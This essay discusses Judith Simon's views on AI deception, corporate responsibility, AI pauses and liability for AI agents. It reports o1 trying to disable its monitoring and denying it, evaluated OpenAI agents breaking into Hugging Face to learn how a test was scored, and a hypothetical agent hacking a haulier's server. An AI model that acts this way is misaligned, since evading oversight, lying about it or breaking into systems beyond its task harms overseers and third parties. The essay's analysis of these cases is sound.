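The communication researcher Felix Simon argued in 2023, with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said that AI makes false content easier to produce, but that such content was already plentiful and most people see little of it because they mainly follow established news. They thought better quality would add little, because people who want to believe a false story don't need it to be polished. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make the messages much more persuasive.

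The 2024 elections mostly proved them right. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in election campaigns and found no intent to deceive in half. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

However, chatbots can change people's views in conversation. In a 2025 study with nearly 77,000 British participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had language models argue with people about political issues. Personalisation made little difference, as the 2023 article had predicted. But training and instructing the models to persuade made them considerably more persuasive, and also tended to make their statements less accurate. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a short conversation with one reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two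 months.

On forged content, the evidence so far favours Felix Simon and his colleagues. The evidence on private conversations, which no journalist can check, is less reassuring. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, found that users became more cautious after ChatGPT had misled them but trusted it more once they saw advantages in using it. Those advantages are little evidence that its answers are true, so the finding fits Judith Simon's worry about misplaced trust fairly well.

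### Can there be deception without a deceiver?

Many philosophers would say that a person deceives only if she means to. Simon drops this condition because the harm can be the same without intent, outsiders often can't find out what somebody intended, and a wider definition makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She admits that the wider definition blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake.

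She defends her view by analogy with discrimination. Under the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, an employer discriminates only if he means to, while under disparate impact it is enough that a practice affects one group worse than another. Workers are equally disadvantaged either way, but disparate treatment is much harder for them to prove in court. Simon wants to treat deception like disparate impact, on the principle that those with more power bear more responsibility for what they do and fail to do.

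The analogy is incomplete because a court can test for disparate impact by comparing how two groups fare, while Simon offers no similar test for telling deception from a user's own carelessness. If Lena's window said "I am a computer program" in large letters and Jonas ignored it, Simon's definition alone wouldn't settle whether the insurer had deceived him. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney proposes a standard that might settle it. Under this standard, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, for instance with relevant information and time to think.

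The word "deception" fits what happened to Jonas better than it fits what the insurer did, and Simon doesn't need it to blame anyone. Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Entwicklung verlangsamen reicht nicht, man muss sie zuerst sicherer machen* (2026) reports that she accused AI companies of negligence, which requires no intent and is a more natural name for what the insurer did with its search box.

Tarsney expects that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction, might one day deceive people for their own ends, a possibility that Simon's four types hardly cover. Something like this had already happened in tests. In December 2024 the research group Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to disable its own monitoring while pursuing a goal, and usually denied it when testers questioned it afterwards. Whether o1 intended this is debatable,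 but neither its developer nor its user had asked it to lie.

### Thinking too little of AI

All Simon's examples of the second type are people who overestimate AI. By her own premise, underestimating it is also an error, and a more likely one as the systems improve. Someone who believed that these systems merely recombine old text would not have expected a model to disprove the unit distance conjecture. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) observes that AI systems can often act much like human experts, and asks how people should choose which of these "pseudoexperts" to rely on. The philosopher Markus Gabriel, more optimistic still, argues in *Interview mit Markus Gabriel* (Frank) that AI can improve our moral judgement.

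Simon replies with John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that his written answers convince Chinese speakers outside the room that he understands the language. Searle concluded that simulating understanding is not the same as understanding, and Simon says the same of empathy. This supports her claim that kind words don't prove that Lena cares. It has no bearing on whether the answers are correct, which someone asking for information needs to know. She also calls it obvious that current systems lack consciousness, although there is no agreed test for consciousness.

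Her second type would be more useful if it covered any gap between what a system can do and what people believe it can do. If Lena tells Jonas that back pain with numbness between the legs is an emergency, the advice is right, but he may ignore it because he has read that chatbots understand nothing. That mistake could harm him far more than believing that Lena is fond of him.

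## Who does she hold responsible for the risks, and what does she want done?

Simon holds the companies that build and sell AI responsible, and she wants them to answer for the harm it does. When interviewers asked in late 2023 whether companies or politicians were driving AI development, she said it was clearly the companies, above all American ones. She thought the main problem was people who throw immature technology onto the market for business reasons and leave others to deal with the consequences.

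She added that the research behind these products is often European or freely available. A team around Björn Ommer in Munich, for example, developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, and she said it was often American companies that turned such work into products. (Stability AI, which launched this one, is a London company.)

She compared ChatGPT's launch to a false start in a race with Google and Microsoft. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. In such a race, a company that doubts whether its model is ready must either release it anyway or lose customers to a less cautious rival.

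### "Doubly negligent"

In 2025, Simon explained to Sommer why she had once called the introduction of ChatGPT a "huge social experiment" (translated). She said that an unfinished system went on the market in November 2022, and the companies then watched what it did around the world without feeling responsible. Afterwards, she said, the same people who had released such systems stoked fears of AI. She called this "doubly negligent" (translated).

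OpenAI has defended early release by arguing that society needs time to adapt and that the company learns from its mistakes while its systems are still fairly weak. This argument has some merit, since teachers who met ChatGPT in 2022 could start changing their examinations before much better models arrived. But it doesn't address who bears the consequences of the mistakes. Simon also said that the company knew about problems such as bias and offered the tool anyway.

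Simon criticized people like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for stoking fears. In 2023 she objected that he had signed a call for a moratorium and was acting as if AI were a force of nature rather than his company's product. The statement he signed that May did not call for a moratorium, although her interviewers had described it as a call to suspend training. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

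Her objection to his tone still holds after this correction. But a warning is negligent only if it is exaggerated or serves to shift the blame, because a manufacturer who knows of a real danger ought to speak up. Tomas Rudl of the German news site netzpolitik.org shares her annoyance. In *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* (2026), he complains that the industry has warned for years about technology it released itself, and that it also sets the terms of the debate.

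### Dependence on a few firms

Simon told Sommer that universities should ask how much they depend on a few technology companies, especially as the geopolitical situation changes. She named "digital sovereignty" as the aim, which for an institution means resilience and as little dependence on these companies as possible. For an individual, it means autonomy, which invasive tracking threatens.

If a university built its tutoring, library search and exam preparation around one American chatbot and the provider doubled the price in May, the university could hardly switch before the July examinations. Being able to switch would make it more sovereign in Simon's sense.

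She named few concrete alternatives. In its 2023 opinion, the Ethics Council had suggested one for social media, a European platform under public-service responsibility that would not need to keep users online for advertisers. For language models, the GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, already runs open models on its own servers for universities. Such a service still depends on the companies that trained the models, but they cannot read students' questions or switch it off.

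In 2023 Simon also supported reducing dependence on other countries. She said German politicians and researchers had been much too naive about working with China, but that ending dialogue could not be the solution.

She is less explicit about the link to democratic control, and did not argue in either interview that powerful AI companies weaken democracy. In 2023 she was concerned with whether governments could enforce rules. She said that regulation applies to the people who develop and use AI rather than to AI itself, and that the penalties have to hurt. In her view, a single country matters too little to the companies, so European states must act together, and the world would eventually need a global agreement.

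Her example was Italy, whose data protection authority used European privacy law to stop ChatGPT temporarily in spring 2023. OpenAI brought it back about four weeks later, after adding an age check and information about its use of data. The authority could block ChatGPT without much disruption because hardly anyone in Italy relied on it yet. If schools, hospitals and tax offices could no longer work without it, officials would think much harder before blocking it, and the company would know that.

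As for penalties that hurt, the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. But the money would not go to the people the company had harmed.

### What kind of danger?

In the magazine interview in autumn 2023, Simon said she did not subscribe to the scenario of AI taking over the world. She was less worried about AI somehow developing on its own than about the people who release it too early. On 8 June that year, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle had published a discussion on whether machines were poised to take control. Universität Hamburg lists Simon as a guest, along with the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber and the AI professor Raúl Rojas, but its announcement gives only the programme's questions.

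Three years later, she was still sceptical of the usual account. In *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?*, an interview for the newspaper taz on 12 October, Bergt (2026) asked her whether AI was as great a danger as wars and the climate crisis. Simon said that was hard to quantify, and that AI is a danger, but not in the way people usually present it. She began her explanation by observing that the public debate was mainly about frontier models, the most capable systems of the day.

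Across her statements, Simon seems to see the danger in companies putting systems into everyday use before they are safe, rather than in a very capable model escaping human control, as in the usual account. The harms she describes include discrimination and deception, which don't require an exceptionally capable model.

An incident that summer does not fully fit either account. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being evaluated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kipper (2026) reported in *Aufsehenerregend* that they were only supposed to solve a test. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

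Nobody had ordered the attack, so it was close to the risk that had worried Simon less in 2023. It also didn't result from a company rushing a product to market, since one of the models involved was unreleased. But OpenAI had designed the test and failed to isolate it, so her view that the company is responsible holds up well, though her ranking of the two worries does not.

Alena Buyx, who chaired the Ethics Council in 2023, now sounds more alarmed about losing control of AI than Simon did then. *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she was worried about the global AI race and pointed out that scientists had been warning of uncontrollable risks for many years. People who put loss of control first argue that a bank can correct a biased lending model next year, but that nobody may be able to correct a system that evades its operators, so even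 a small probability of this deserves priority. Simon could answer that people already face discrimination, and that debating the end of humanity can delay help for them.

### Pause, slow down or make it safe first?

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Simon was torn about the idea. Her first impulse was that a pause would be good, whether or not it was realistic, though she admitted that this might sound naive. She knew some of the first signatories from joint research, but she distrusted others, such as Elon Musk, who had his own AI project. She also thought many people had signed only to send a signal.

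The question of an AI pause came up again on 6 June 2026, when the radio station WDR 5 interviewed her under the headline "Do we need an AI pause, and what would it achieve?" (translated). Her answer isn't clear from the headline. Universität Hamburg introduced the interview by saying that the AI company Anthropic was demanding an interruption of AI development.

That may overstate the company's position. *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) responded in September to an appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, which other AI executives supported. The appeal was for slower development and better control across the industry, which is much less than a stop.

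Two days after that collection of statements appeared, Deutschlandfunk broadcast an interview with Simon. The station's headline was that slowing AI development is not enough and that AI must first be made safer. The headline doesn't include her reasons, but a company that takes twelve months instead of six to finish a model can still release it with the same faults. A safety requirement would hold the model back until someone had dealt with them.

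It would also require someone to decide when a model is safe enough. Hagendorff and colleagues favoured regulation and evaluation, and thought the risks were real but hard to measure. If the tests are poor, a company can pass them with an unsafe model, or a regulator can keep a harmless one off the market for years.

Supporters of a coordinated pause can use Simon's image of the false start. If each company expects its rivals to carry on, none can risk spending a year on safety. A joint stop that outsiders can verify would give all of them that year, so a pause might help achieve what she wants. It would need the kind of international agreement she called for in 2023. Politicians have moved a little in this direction. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that 22 heads of state and government want stricter international oversight of the most capable systems, though critics warn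 of a sham solution.

The companies' call to slow down can be a good proposal even if it is self-interested, and governments could adopt it on terms the companies would not have chosen. Experts quoted by Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, did not believe that altruism was behind the call. A market leader has little to lose from a slowdown that also holds back its competitors.

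### Who pays when nobody ordered the attack?

On 23 September 2026 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview with Simon on how to prevent AI models from attacking companies and private individuals. Its headline quotes her: "Companies must be liable for what they delegate to AI agents" (translated). iRights.Lab's *prompt ausgabe juli 2025* had already asked whether an agent's developer, provider or user should pay for the damage the agent does.

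Suppose a furniture dealer in Kassel tells an AI agent to find cheaper deliveries. The agent discovers a security gap in a haulier's server, copies the price lists and corrupts the order database in the process. The haulier's lorries stand idle for three days, costing the firm €80,000. Neither the dealer nor the developer wanted the agent to break into any system.

In *Wer haftet für KI-Agenten?* (Hauser, 2026), the lawyers Benedikt Flöter and Charlotte Petrasch explain that AI agents are not legal subjects, so the haulier must find a person or company to sue.

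Under German law, whoever is to blame for damaging a legally protected interest must as a rule compensate for it, as Gless and Seelmann write in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*. The haulier would have to show that the dealer had been careless, for instance by giving the agent unrestricted internet access and ignoring warnings. German courts have treated the destruction of stored data as damage to property, so the corrupted database is a good basis for a claim. The copied price lists are a weaker one. If the dealer followed the instructions and monitored the agent, the claim will probably fail.

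The haulier could also sue the developer for a faulty design. Once a claimant has proved a defect, German courts expect the manufacturer to show that it was not at fault. But proving the defect is hard when the agent may behave quite differently on the next run.

A new EU directive on product liability offers limited help. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. However, only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose family photos the agent had deleted might get compensation from the developer, but the haulage company would get none under this directive. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that it had not put the product on the market or into service, which could matter for models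 still in testing. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but dropped it in 2025.

In *Freilaufende KI-Agenten*, a commentary on ten attacks by AI agents, Cornelißen (2026) argues that nobody pays if nobody wanted the attack. That overstates the position under German law, where carelessness is enough for liability, but the haulier could easily end up without compensation. Cornelißen wants whoever commissions an agent to be liable, and a company that tests its own agent to be liable as the agent's manufacturer.

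The FAZ headline doesn't make clear whether Simon means liability without fault, and the effect of her proposal depends on that. If she only means that a company can't blame its agent, German law is already close to that. If she means liability without fault, the dealer would be like a German car owner, who generally has to pay for injuries the car causes even if nobody drove carelessly. The haulier would then only have to prove that the dealer's agent caused the damage. The dealer would want insurance, and a sensible insurer would ask what the agent could access before setting the premium.

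The word "delegate" in the headline raises another difficulty. The dealer delegated the task, but since 2023 Simon has complained about companies that develop AI and pass the consequences on. Unless the dealer could recover the money from the developer, a small business would pay for a large company's mistake. Responsibility was simpler to assign in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had both developed the agents and set them to work.

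Schäfer reported in *KI-Hacks* in August that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked other systems on their own, and that this posed problems for American law. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, according to taz's *Unabsichtlicher Hackerangriff* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Lawyers may argue for years about what OpenAI could have foreseen, a question that would matter much less under strict liability.

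### Prison for chief executives

According to *Schäden durch KI-Agenten* (2026), a November 2026 notice on the German-language financial site FinanzNachrichten, Simon suggested a tougher measure, prison sentences for chief executives. The notice contrasted the years in prison that hackers face with the indifference that follows when AI agents do the same. About a day later, *Haftstrafe für KI-Bosse?* (2026), in the Austrian tabloid Heute, presented the suggestion as a demand by an unnamed "IT ethics expert" (translated).

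These headlines are editors' summaries, not her own words. They do not specify an offence or how much an executive would have to have known, and a criminal court would need both.

Under German criminal law, only individuals can be punished, although authorities can impose administrative fines on companies. In the Kassel case, the haulier can sue the dealer's firm without working out which employee made the mistake. But a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person is guilty of something that was already a crime when they did it. Breaking into computers and altering data are crimes only if done intentionally.

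Under German law, though, an executive can act intentionally without wanting a break-in, if she regards it as a real possibility and accepts it. A prosecutor might have a case if her engineers had reported that agents kept escaping from the test environment and she let the test continue, but not if nobody had told her. Germany would need a new offence to imprison an executive for a merely careless break-in. But negligence that kills or injures people is already a crime, so managers could face trial today if their careless test shut down a hospital's ventilators.

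One advantage of prison over fines is that executives can't pass it on to shareholders. But if an executive's sentence depends on what she knew, she has a reason not to ask. A new offence would therefore work better if it punished failure to test and supervise agents properly, regardless of what the executive knew.

### Would strict liability help the largest companies?

Critics of strict liability fear that it would discourage useful work. A hospital might stop using an agent that finds dangerous drug combinations because the hospital would have to pay for the agent's rare mistakes, while nobody would sue it for the combinations its doctors overlook. The evidence from other industries is mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers introduced more new products as their expected liability costs rose from low to moderate, and fewer when the costs became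 very high.

Strict liability could also work against Simon's wish for less dependence on a few firms. OpenAI could easily pay the haulier's €80,000, but a start-up in Leipzig that builds agents on an open model might not find an insurer. If it closed, its customers would probably move to one of the big American providers. Compulsory insurance and a cap on damages would help the start-up, but a cap would also weaken the incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

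Those accidents are the best argument for a pause, or for putting loss of control first. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking such damage. In 2024 the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts partly remedy this by awarding punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could have led to a disaster too large to compensate. German courts do not award punitive damages, so regulators there would have to create the same pressure with fines, before anything irreparable happened.
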